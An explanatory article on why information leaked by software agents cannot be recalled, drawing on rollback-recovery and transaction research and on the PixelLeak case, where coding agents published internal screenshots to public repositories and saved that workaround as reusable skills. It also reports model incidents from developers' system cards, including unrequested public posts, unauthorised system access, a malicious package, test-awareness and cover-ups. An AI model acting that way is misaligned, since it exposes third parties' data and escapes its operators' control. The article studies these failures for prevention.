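# Irrecallable copies created by software agents: leaked data, exposed credentials and sent messages

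## Why some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone

An irrecallable copy is a copy of information that the original holder can no longer reach, change or destroy. People made such copies long before computers, whenever they posted a letter or sold a pamphlet. Software agents now make them too, often within seconds of starting a task. An agent is a program that uses a language model (a system that generates text) to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Its operator is the person or organisation it acts for.

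The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it, such as a file name and the file's new contents. An ordinary program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and so on until the task ends.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a billing program. The agent reads the project's files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, and posts the change for colleagues to review on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Every step before the posting happens on machines the developer controls. Posting the change is an external effect, meaning one that reaches beyond the operator's own systems. If the agent included a test file with real customer names and the project is public, anyone who opens the page can save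 the names, and GitHub may already have emailed part of the text to people who follow the project.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the main difference between an agent's mistakes and a chatbot's is that an agent's can have lasting effects. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing else has changed. A sent message or submitted form persists whatever the agent does next, and a bad step early in a long task also limits which corrections are possible later. They cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test of agents in 144 simulated cases where the users meant no harm. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and the failures included both deleted data and exposed private data. The rate is for models of that time and is a poor guide to current ones, but deletion and exposure are still very different problems for the operator.

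### Deleted files and disclosed files

An operator can repair a deletion if it has access to one good copy of the file. Programmers usually have one because they keep code in a repository, which stores the files with their full history of changes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents that retain information between tasks, that coding agents therefore work on material that can already be restored. The repair can still fail if the last backup is old or if the agent had the power to delete the backups too. Even when a deletion is permanent, the loss does not grow afterward, and the operator can find out what is missing.

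To undo a disclosure, the operator would have to find and destroy every copy and make the readers forget what they read. It cannot delete copies from systems outside its control, which may include a colleague's laptop, a stranger's download folder, or the mail server of a company it has never dealt with. Because it cannot inspect these systems either, it cannot count the copies or confirm that none is left.

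After a disclosure, containment can still limit further harm, but it does not restore the earlier state. For example, taking down the page with the customer names keeps new readers from seeing them, but people who have already saved the file still have their copies.

### The output commit problem

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work on one task by exchanging messages, ran into this limit decades ago while trying to make those systems survive crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the usual remedy. Each process (a running program) periodically saves its state, called a checkpoint, to storage that survives a failure, and after a crash it restarts from its last checkpoint.

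Messages make it harder to undo a process's work by rolling it back to a checkpoint. If process A sends a message to process B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint older than the message, then B has received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. To make the two consistent again, B must also roll back to a point before the message arrived. If B had sent messages after that point, the processes that received them may have to roll back too. In a bad case, the rollbacks continue to the start of the computation and all the work is lost. Engineers call this the domino effect, and much of the work on rollback recovery went into avoiding it.

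All of this assumes that the receiver can roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues give two examples of receivers that cannot, a printer that has printed a character and a cash machine that has paid out notes. They model all such receivers as one process, the "outside world process", which exchanges messages with the system but can never return to an earlier state. Before the system sends a message to the outside world, it must therefore ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails afterwards. This is known as the output commit problem.

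One solution is to record every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, on safe storage, and to hold back any output until the record is complete. After a crash, the process replays the recorded events in their original order and returns to its earlier state, in which it had already paid out the notes. Holding back output causes a delay, which Elnozahy and colleagues measure as the time between a system issuing an output and that output reaching the outside world.

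Solving the output commit problem does not make it possible to unsend a message. A cash machine that solves it will still have a record of a withdrawal after a power cut and will not pay out twice, but it cannot get the money back. Elnozahy and colleagues also restrict their survey to failures in which a process stops, and exclude those in which it keeps running and does the wrong thing. An agent that posts a customer file has not crashed, and perfect recovery would return it to the state in which it had already posted the file. The distinction between states that a system can restore and a world that it cannot still applies to agents, as does the fact that the operator fully controls an output only until its release.

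### Real actions and compensation

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions of a computer system by whether they can be undone. The paper is about transactions, which are groups of actions that a system either completes in full or cancels without leaving any effect. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone once they have happened, and Gray's examples are the operation of cash dispensers and airplane wings.

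Messages can fit more than one class. Gray lists ordinary message operations as protected, presumably because a transaction system can hold a message until the transaction completes and discard it if the transaction fails. Once the message is in a stranger's mailbox, however, it has the characteristics of a real action. Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, who could undo his entry into the Labyrinth by following the string he had unwound on the way in, but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

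Gray's rule is to defer real actions. During a transaction, the system only records that it intends to dispense the cash. When the transaction commits, meaning that every part of it has succeeded and the result is final, the system performs its list of deferred actions. Each action has a sequence number, so if a crash makes the system start the list again, it can recognise and skip the actions it has already performed.

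Deferring an action works only where the rest of the task can continue without its result, and in many tasks it can't. Gray gives the example of a human travel agent who must book flights, then a car, then a hotel. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, and the travel agent needs the airline's answer before settling the rest. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent cannot erase the bookings and has to cancel each one with a further transaction. Gray calls these compensating transactions and compares them with the old accounting rule of correcting a wrong entry by adding a new one, never by erasing it. Where no programmed correction exists, he suggests that the system might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

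Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned this practice into a general scheme. A long transaction ties up parts of a database and keeps shorter jobs waiting, so they proposed splitting it into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga. Other transactions can run between these steps. The database system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend any completed steps. In the travel example, if the hotel is full, the system cancels the car and then the flight.

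The drawback of the scheme is that outsiders can see each step as soon as it completes, possibly well before the whole saga has succeeded or failed. In the meantime, someone else may have missed the last seat on the flight. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a paper on database recovery, describes compensation as reversing the meaning of a transaction without physically restoring the earlier state. Compensation deliberately leaves intact whatever other transactions did after reading the data. The resulting state is consistent, but it may differ from the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never run.

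For agents, the term "compensating action" can be a little wider, meaning a later action intended to offset an earlier one that nobody can undo, such as a correction or a refund. How much it achieves depends on what went wrong. A refund nearly reverses a mistaken payment, since money is interchangeable and the customer ends up with the same amount. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave harder cases, a hole drilled in a piece of metal and a fired missile, and used the word "compensated" for them with evident reserve. A disclosed file is closer to the missile. The operator can warn the customers named in it, apologise and pay damages, which may each matter a great deal to them, but the file's readers are in the same position as the transactions that had already read the data, and they still know what they read.

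### Three kinds of rollback

In research on language-model agents, "rollback" covers several operations that differ in how easily an effect can be undone. Ding and colleagues distinguish three. Internal-state rollback reverts something in the agent's own memory, such as a stored fact. Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of a task that stopped halfway. External-effect rollback undoes a side effect that has already happened, such as a payment or a deletion. In the billing example, the agent may have stored a wrong note about how the project formats dates, which the operator can revert. It may also have changed three of five files before the tests failed, which is easy to repair from the repository's history. The posted customer names are an external effect, so what the operator can undo depends on what other people's systems allow.

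Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. They judge that external-effect rollback is even rarer than the total of 27 suggests, but they did not count the three kinds of rollback separately. The survey treats 27 as an estimate with a margin of several works, because when a second person labelled a sample, the two coders agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as involving rollback. That margin is small compared with the gap between 27 and 269.

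The count covers research papers, so it does not show how many commercial products offer some form of undo. Not all of the scarcity is due to neglect, because some external effects, such as strangers reading a file, have no counter-operation that a researcher could build into an agent. The few works that bring compensating transactions to agents concentrate on effects that do have one, such as a payment that can be refunded or a booking that can be cancelled.

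Rolling back an agent's own state can even add to its external effects. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored to a checkpoint may repeat its recent tool calls in slightly different form, so the receiving services treat them as new requests and may, for example, send a payment twice. The crash-recovery methods of the 1990s avoided this problem because a process that replays the same recorded events produces the same output, and Gray's sequence numbers let a system discard repeats. A language model restarted from the same point may word its request differently, so neither safeguard works unless the agent's software records which actions it has already taken and blocks repeats.

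The common tests for agents give developers little reason to attend to effects that cannot be undone. Ding and colleagues found that benchmarks with consequential actions count a payment or an external message as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether the agent recorded what someone would need to trace and repair it later. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that the developers of HAL, an evaluation framework, observed that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

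### The comparison with a car crash

Machines caused irreversible harm long before software agents did, and a car crash can be fatal, which few leaks are. But the harm from a leak can keep spreading. A crash spends the car's energy within seconds on whatever is in the way, and the car can do more harm only if someone drives it again. Copying a leaked file takes almost no effort at any distance, and every copy can be the source of more. Even if the operator switches the agent off a second after it posts the file, the number of copies can go on rising for years. Gray's category of real actions includes both the airplane wing and the dispensed banknote because it considers only whether an action is reversible, not whether its effect can multiply by itself.

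Car crashes and leaks differ less than they first appear to. A fault in a car's design or software can recur across a whole fleet and injure people in many places. Each crash still requires another car on the road in the wrong conditions, though, and the manufacturer or a regulator can prevent more by taking the cars off the road. Many leaks, meanwhile, never spread. If an agent posts a file to a public page and the operator removes it before any person or program has opened it, no outside copy exists and the removal has in effect undone the disclosure. The site's access records may show that nobody opened the page, if the company that runs the site keeps such records and will share them. Without them, an operator who has found no sign of a copy cannot tell whether nobody saw the file or somebody saved it and has not yet used it.

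## Internal files and private data disclosed by agents

Coding agents have posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages, according to *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026. The images include billing records and pictures of unreleased features. In the cases Glow describes, a developer had asked an agent for ordinary work, and the agent published the images while doing it. None of these cases began with an attack.

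### How the screenshots became public

Each case that Glow investigated began with a change to how a program looks, such as a fix to a page's layout. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a GitHub page where colleagues read and comment on the code before it joins the project. Reviewers can't see the visual result from code alone, so the developers asked their agents for pictures from before and after the change.

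A person can add a picture to a GitHub comment by dragging it into the comment box in a web browser. Coding agents usually work from a command line, and until 1 September GitHub's command-line program could write only text, so an agent could describe a change there but not attach a picture of it. GitHub (2026) acknowledged this limit when removing it.

It could still store the picture elsewhere and link to it from the pull request. The obvious place was the project's own repository, but companies usually keep unreleased work in private repositories, which only people with permission can open. According to the explanation that an agent generated in a test by Glow, GitHub fetches linked images anonymously, so a picture in a private repository shows up as a broken image. Agents therefore created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request.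 The reviewers saw the pictures they had asked for and had little reason to check where the files were.

According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), a Japanese account of the findings, the agents first tried a private repository in the developer's personal account. They made a public one after either the upload failed or the reviewers could not see the private one.

In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews, by default to a public repository. Glow reports that at several large organisations the agent found gitshot and used it to get round the command line's limit. More than 100 public accounts exposed internal work through gitshot, and at one payments company four employees each had a public gitshot repository.

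### What the pictures contained

A screenshot taken to show that a fix works also captures any private data on the screen. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent did so, created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted the screenshots there. They showed billing records for a utility company and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. The utility faced any harm from the exposure, but it could not remove the images and probably had no way of knowing about them.

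At a financial services firm, the images showed the internal console for treasury and settlement work and a screen for withdrawing dollars on behalf of a named institutional client. Two of the files were recordings that walked through the console for moving money, so they also showed the order in which staff do things.

Glow found the images in more than 900 repositories, an average of roughly 14 per repository. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the exact number of organisations as 343, an average of just under 40 images per organisation. These averages are a poor guide to a typical case because one software vendor accounted for more than a thousand of the images.

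### A workaround saved for reuse

The vendor's agents began posting screenshots publicly in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen of them had saved the method as a skill, a file of written instructions that agents load when a task requires it. The skill applied to every item on the engineers' list of development work. The agents then uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

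Without a skill, each agent that meets the same obstacle has to find its own way around it, and some will stop and ask. Once the workaround is in a skill, agents serving other engineers repeat it without meeting the obstacle, so nothing prompts them to stop. Anyone reading the record of a later session would see an agent following the team's usual procedure rather than struggling with a restriction.

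Ding and colleagues' distinction between kinds of rollback fits the vendor's situation well. The skill is part of the agents' internal state, and an engineer can delete it in a moment. That stops new uploads, but the thousand files already uploaded stay public. If the engineer removed the files without deleting the skill, the agents would post new ones with the next ticket.

### The laboratory test

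To see how an agent arrives at such a step, Glow set up a small project, a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper, in a private repository. The researchers asked Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to change the colour of the game's header and show them the result. The agent, running the Opus 5 model, could not display the pictures from the private repository, so it created a new public repository and put two screenshots in it.

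Language models of this kind generate working notes before they act, and Glow printed part of the notes from this run. In them, the agent wrote that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository had to contain only the game's single file. It concluded that hosting the images elsewhere was "the only way" to satisfy both requirements. It could instead have left the images on the developer's machine and reported that it was unable to attach them. In the printed notes, the agent treated displaying the images as a technical problem and didn't mention whether the public should see them.

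Pictures of a Minesweeper header can hardly harm anyone, so this test doesn't show whether the same model would have published a screen full of billing records. The leaks at real companies are better evidence that some agents do. Glow calls the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but the only example it printed comes from a single run in its own laboratory, which shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

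### Why the companies did not notice

Security teams generally watch their company's GitHub accounts. Glow found that in 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository created under an employee's own username. At the manufacturer, the agent ran on the employee's laptop and the images were never in the company's part of GitHub, so the security team had nothing to find. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* suggests that the developers were probably unaware too, since the pull request looked normal.

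Ordinary checks also fail for technical reasons. Programs that scan repositories for sensitive material read text and cannot detect a customer's name in an image. Some of the images were attached to a release, GitHub's way of packaging a finished version of a program. Files attached this way do not appear in the repository's list of files, so a person who opens the repository may think it is empty.

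The 93% also affects how a company can respond, because its administrators can't delete the first public copy when the repository is in an employee's personal account. A current employee can remove it quickly when asked. Former employees are harder, because the company has to find them and persuade them to help with a repository they may never have known about. For this reason, Glow advises companies to begin with everyone who has contributed to their private code, including people who have left.

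Glow advises a company that finds leaked pictures to remove them everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and replace any password or key that is legible in them. The company can only ask the people it knows have copies.

Since 1 September 2026, version 2.99.0 of GitHub's command-line program has been able to attach images and video to a pull request, and GitHub notes that coding agents can use the feature too. The user needs permission to write to the repository. The feature does not yet cover GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. Glow published four weeks later, but some press coverage, such as *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), still described image upload as possible only in the browser. The update removes the original reason for the workaround, but only for developers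 who install it. An agent with a saved skill may also keep using the old method until somebody edits the instructions.

### How reliable the PixelLeak figures are

Glow sells security products for employees' computers, which is where its report locates the problem. A large number of leaks is good for its business, though the number may still be right. Some of the account has outside support. GitHub confirmed in an announcement that the command line could not attach images, and anyone with a coding agent can repeat the Minesweeper test.

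The totals are harder to check because Glow did not name the organisations and, as Mynavi News notes, has not published how it found or counted the images. The articles in the technology press repeat Glow's figures without adding their own counts. Gitshot labels its uploads in a recognisable way, which makes them easier to find than pictures in a repository with an arbitrary name. If the researchers relied on such labels, gitshot's share of one third may be too high and the overall total too low. Glow expects that other organisations are also affected.

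The 13,000 images also vary widely in importance. They include billing records and a client's withdrawal screen, but presumably also many pictures of buttons and menus that would be of little interest to a competitor. Glow gives examples of the serious cases but doesn't say what share of the total they make up.

Glow also has not said whether outsiders took any of the images, so the affected organisations can't tell whether outside copies exist. Glow's own researchers, who are outsiders themselves, saw enough of the images to describe what they contained. Even organisations that acted on the first warnings, which Glow began sending on 9 September, may have had images online since July.

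### Disclosures found by the developers of the models

Companies that build AI models also use them internally and can inspect the full record of a session, which Glow could not do for the agents at other companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks, and includes a short list of incidents from testing and early use inside the company. In one, an earlier version of the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing a few files, against the employee's intent. Anthropic classes this as a reckless leak of internal technical material. It uses "reckless" for cases where a model appears to ignore common sense or explicit safety limits, and generally does not mean the word as a claim about the model's reasoning.

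Another incident on the list took place during a security test. Without being asked, an earlier version of the model posted details of one of its methods on several public websites. The sites were hard to find, so fewer people were likely to read the posts, but like the PixelLeak repositories they were open to anyone.

The gist and the PixelLeak images differ in what the user had asked for. The PixelLeak developers wanted reviewers to see the pictures, and the agents chose a method that also made them public. Glow concludes that those agents "just didn't consider the security implications". Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview gives some reason for caution here. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found patterns associated with rule violation and security risk, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. They studied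 a different model and did not examine the PixelLeak cases, but their result means that a lack of concern in an agent's notes is weak evidence about what produced the action.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, not all of them leaks. In one, the model shut down other people's computing jobs along with the one it had been told to stop. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic believes the final version is greatly improved, though not entirely free of such behaviour. It also argues that better behaviour on average may not reduce harm, because people give a more capable model harder work and wider access and watch it less closely, so its rare mistakes can do more damage. Anthropic urged the outside organisations that received the model not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

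One disclosure at the AI company OpenAI is unusual because its later use is documented. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but also opened a pull request on the public GitHub page of a contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. More people may have used the information, since readers who didn't enter the contest would have left no trace.

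Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found that Claude models had reached the internet during the company's own tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to a BleepingComputer article listed in the AI Incident Database, a model also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it.

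### Data opened to a company's own staff

In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours other employees could access data. Meta said that no user data was mishandled.

A person with the necessary access opened the data by acting on text the agent had posted. Stopping agents from changing permissions would therefore not have prevented the incident, but requiring a person to approve agents' posts might have.

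A disclosure of this kind is much easier to contain than one on a public web page. Employees sign in under their own names, so a company that records access to its data can list who opened what during the two hours. If nobody opened anything, closing the access undoes the disclosure; otherwise, the company can speak to everyone on the list. It can search the laptops and mail systems it manages and delete any copies it finds, so those do not count as outside copies. Staff are also bound by their contracts and could lose their jobs for sharing the data.

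The developer's screenshots ended up in a public repository, which people can read without signing in. The company may therefore be unable to list who saw them, and it has no authority over any reader it does identify.

Containment inside a company has limits too. Access logs may show that someone opened a database but not which entries they read, and an employee can photograph a screen or send a file to a private address. Meta's statement does not rule out improper access, because people can see data they should not have seen without mishandling it afterwards. The statement also rests on Meta's own investigation, which outsiders cannot repeat.

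### What tests measure

These cases are known only because someone noticed them, so they are a poor guide to how often agents disclose private data. *CI-Work* (2026) instead tests agents in simulated company work, where they must search internal information and pass some of it on. It judges them by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that sharing information is wrong when it breaks a setting's norms about who should receive what. For example, an employee's salary belongs in a message to the payroll office but not in one to the whole team.

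In each CI-Work scenario, the agent has to separate the information the recipient needs from sensitive information it should leave out. The scenarios cover five directions in which information moves within an organisation, including upward to more senior staff and sideways between colleagues. CI-Work finds a persistent trade-off between usefulness and privacy in the most advanced models, and it gets worse as the amount and density of the data approach those of a real company. This is plausible, since an agent that gathers more material is more likely to include the necessary facts but also has more sensitive ones to filter out.

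*VisualLeakBench* (2026) tests whether models that accept images will repeat personal details that appear in them. This is a different failure from PixelLeak, because an agent that never repeats those details could still post a screenshot containing them.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts and other working tools, and some deliberately tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents disclosed sensitive information in some of the cases described. Live agents are closer to real use than a simulation is, but the study is a collection of cases and was not designed to measure how often agents disclose information. People trying to cause failures will also find more of them than ordinary users would.

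A leak rate from a test such as CI-Work can't be read as a rate for real work either. The designers put sensitive information into every scenario, because otherwise there would be nothing to measure, while many real tasks involve none. The real rate is the chance of a leak when sensitive information is present, multiplied by the share of tasks in which it is present. For illustration, if an agent leaks in 20% of test scenarios and one real task in 50 resembles them, it would leak in 0.4% of real tasks. An organisation that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would still have 40 leaks a day. The share of tasks that contain sensitive information differs from one employer to another, and a benchmark cannot measure it.

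Tests can also make agents look safer than they are. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first used them internally. The incidents happened during long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests struggled to imitate. OpenAI's existing tests also failed to capture the behaviour of the model that posted to the contest page, which kept trying for an hour when earlier models had given up. OpenAI has since built new tests from the incidents. Even replaying a real session may not produce the same action twice, partly because the models' output varies at random.

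A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The concern for leaks is that an agent might handle a file more carefully in a simulation than on a developer's laptop. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evidence that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. Anthropic thought this figure low enough, alongside its other evidence, to trust its overall picture of the model.

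A better estimate would have to come from records of real sessions, and the companies that run the agents hold those records. Anthropic has measured a different behaviour this way. Its monitoring of Claude Code sessions found clear cases of earlier versions of Mythos Preview covering up their own wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts. To get a similar figure for disclosures, someone would have to decide whether the user had wanted each of the agent's public posts to be public. Even that might be hard in the PixelLeak cases, because the developers had asked for the pictures and had probably never said who should not see them.

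## Why deletion and deletion requests leave copies behind

Suppose the developer in the billing example notices the customer names an hour after the agent posted them to the public GitHub project, and deletes the test file. The file disappears from the project's page but stays in the repository's history. Git, the program that records this history, saves each set of changes as a commit, and the deletion only adds another commit. Anyone who opens the commit that added the file can still read the names.

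Other people may also have the file by then. Programmers usually work on a clone, which is a complete copy of a repository and its history on their own computer. GitHub users can make a fork, a copy of someone else's project under their own account. Automated programs copy public pages for search engines, archives and collections of AI training text. If the project publishes its code as an installable package, other computers copy the package too.

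| Where the file may be | Who can remove it | How long removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| The project's history | The operator, by rewriting the history | As long as it takes to coordinate everyone who works on the project |
| GitHub's cached pages and old pull requests | GitHub's support staff, on request | GitHub gives no deadline |
| A stranger's fork | The fork's owner, or GitHub after a valid complaint | From about a business day to weeks if the owner objects |
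| A clone | Whoever has the computer | No limit |
| A package registry | The publisher, under the registry's rules | Moments, if the rules allow it |
| A mirror of the registry | Whoever runs the mirror | No limit |
| Search results | The search company | Usually days, once the page has gone |
| A web archive | The archive's staff, if they agree | No fixed time |
| A crawl that AI developers have downloaded | Each developer | No limit |

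### Repository history and forks

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains how to rewrite a project's history so that none of its commits contains the file. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the commits before it, so changing an old commit changes the identifiers of all the later ones. Tools that rely on the old identifiers break, and reviewers may lose their comments on unfinished work. Colleagues must discard or carefully repair their older clones, because updating one and uploading it in the usual way brings the file back.

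Rewriting a repository's history can also draw attention to the removed file. GitHub warns that people with an old clone can find what the owner removed by looking at where the old and new histories diverge.

Even a perfect rewrite changes only the project's own history. The old commit may still be readable in forks, in pull requests that refer to it and on pages that GitHub has cached. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, explains that GitHub saves storage by keeping a repository and its forks in one network with a shared set of commits. A commit deleted from one of them stays visible across the network.

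*How bad can it git?* (2019), a summary of a study of leaked keys, reports that the researchers could recover the full contents of deleted commits. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov later described an overwritten commit that GitHub still held after ten years. He believes GitHub keeps such commits forever and guesses that it needs them for features such as forks and pull requests.

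GitHub can remove them, but the owner has to ask. Its support staff can delete the affected pull requests or cut their links to the commit, clear the cached pages and purge the data from storage. They do this only after the owner has cleaned up everything else, and only if no fork still refers to the commit. GitHub won't tell the owner how to contact people who have forked the project, so one stranger who made a fork during that hour and ignores messages can block the purge.

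GitHub also declines to help if replacing a leaked password or key would remove the risk. This rule should not exclude the billing file, because the developer can't replace the customers' names.

Deleting the whole project can also leave copies behind. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, if an owner makes a public repository private and then deletes it, its public forks remain. GitHub does delete a person's fork of a private repository when that person loses access to the original, but any clone on the person's own computer stays there.

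Changing a repository from private to public makes all its commits visible, including commits that people made only in forks of it. An agent that changes this setting to share one picture could therefore publish work that colleagues never added to the main project.

Some records of the project are also outside GitHub's control. GH Archive, an independent project, saves the public log of activity on GitHub, and its entries remain after an owner overwrites a commit. It does not copy the files, so if GitHub purges a commit, the archive keeps only a record that the commit existed. Brizinov used it to check commits that people had overwritten since 2020 and found thousands of passwords and keys that still worked. Truffle Security's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* accepts that GitHub documents the underlying design openly, but criticises it because ordinary users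 assume that outsiders can never reach anything in a private repository. Truffle Security, like GitGuardian, sells tools for finding leaked keys, but GitHub's own documentation confirms the main point.

### Package registries and their mirrors

If the billing program is a package that other programmers install, the agent may also have released a new version with the test file inside, and copies then spread much faster. npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, described the process in *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, last updated in 2020. Several thousand mirrors, run by private individuals for their own purposes, copy each public package within two or three seconds. When a publisher deletes a package, npm passes the deletion on to the mirrors but can't make them act on it. npm called private data published this way "irreversibly public"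 and said it heard from someone who had made this mistake once or twice a week.

Under npm's current policy, a publisher can remove a package during its first 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. Otherwise npm recommends deprecating the package, which attaches a warning but leaves it downloadable. The rules protect people whose programs would break if a package disappeared, but they also make the most widely used packages, which have the most outside copies, the hardest to remove.

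PyPI lets publishers of Python packages "yank" a release. Installation programs then skip it unless someone asks for that exact version. This works for a release with a bug but not for a leak, because the file stays on the server. Even removing a package from a registry comes too late for anyone who has already installed it, as happened with the malicious package that a Claude model published.

### Search engines, archives and crawls

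Search engines are among the easier holders of copies to deal with. Google stopped offering cached copies of pages in 2024, but it can still show a few words of a deleted page until it visits the address again. Anyone can ask Google to refresh a result whose page has gone or changed, so the developer has to delete the file first.

Web archives keep old pages on purpose. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves public pages in its Wayback Machine, and any visitor can use it to save a page immediately. The Archive considers requests to exclude pages but does not promise to grant them. Common Crawl, another non-profit, regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages, which AI companies have used to train language models. It could remove a page from its own files, but not from the copies developers have already downloaded.

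These services visit most pages only occasionally, so they may all miss the billing file if it is online for an hour, but they have many more chances to find it in a month. Quick deletion helps largely by shortening this exposure window, the time between a disclosure and the moment the owner cuts off access. It also stops new casual readers, such as a customer who looks up their own name. It helps least on npm, where mirrors copy packages within seconds, and more on an obscure web page.

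### Complaints to GitHub about other people's copies

When a copy is in a stranger's GitHub account, the operator can complain to GitHub through one of several procedures, depending on the content.

The first is for private information. GitHub offers it as an exceptional service for material that poses a specific security risk, such as physical danger, identity theft or unauthorised access to a system. Passwords and government identity numbers qualify, but internal server names usually don't unless the complainant can explain the threat. The complainant must link to each file and give the relevant line numbers. In most cases, GitHub then asks the user to remove the material, and disables the repository if the user doesn't respond in time. If the user disputes the complaint, GitHub generally leaves the two sides to settle it. GitHub doesn't say how long its review will take.

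A file with only customer names might not pass this test, but one that also listed their identity numbers would. GitHub has a separate privacy form for requests about personal data that poses no security risk.

The second procedure is for copyright. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a website from liability for what its users post if it removes material after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub promptly disables a repository if the complaint covers all of it. If the complaint covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to remove them. A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material unless the complainant shows within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court.

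GitHub does not investigate forks itself, so the complainant has to list the ones that infringe. When a fork network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the complainant swears, based on a representative sample, that most of the forks infringe.

This procedure is faster and better defined than the first, but it only helps copyright owners. Copyright would cover the code of a test file, but US law does not protect plain facts such as a list of names. The procedure is better suited to the unreleased features in the PixelLeak screenshots, since a company normally owns the copyright in its own designs.

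### The Claude Code takedowns

Anthropic tried copyright takedowns in March 2026 after publishing the source code of Claude Code by mistake. The leaked program is an agent, but no agent caused the leak. *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that the release process had several manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". The case is still a useful test of takedowns, because what happens to a file after its release does not depend on who released it.

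Companies usually ship a program in a compressed form that is hard to read. A source map is an extra file that links this form back to the original code, which helps programmers trace faults. According to the security company Trend Micro, the settings for Claude Code's npm package did not exclude source maps, so the release included one. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 code files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Anthropic said that the leak exposed no customer data or credentials. Anthropic withdrew the package version, but within hours people had posted copies of the code on GitHub. A post on the social network X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views.

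Anthropic's takedown notice led GitHub to disable about 8,100 repositories, most of them lawful. GitHub also disabled the forks that many developers had made of Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code. The French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* reports a spokesperson's explanation that the repository named in the notice belonged to the same network of forks as the official one. GitHub's rule for large networks may explain how one notice affected so many repositories.

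*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of the roughly 8,100 repositories, and GitHub restored the rest. The 8,100 in the article's title is the number of repositories, not notices. Some commentary, such as theinnovationattorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak*, makes the bigger mistake of treating the 8,100 repositories as copies of the leaked code. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the copies.

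A single notice often affects many repositories. GitHub's figures for 2025, cited by Jenkins, show that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice. Notices can quickly disable many copies, but also the work of people who copied nothing. Jenkins points out that the law encourages websites to act fast and does not require a court to look at the evidence first.

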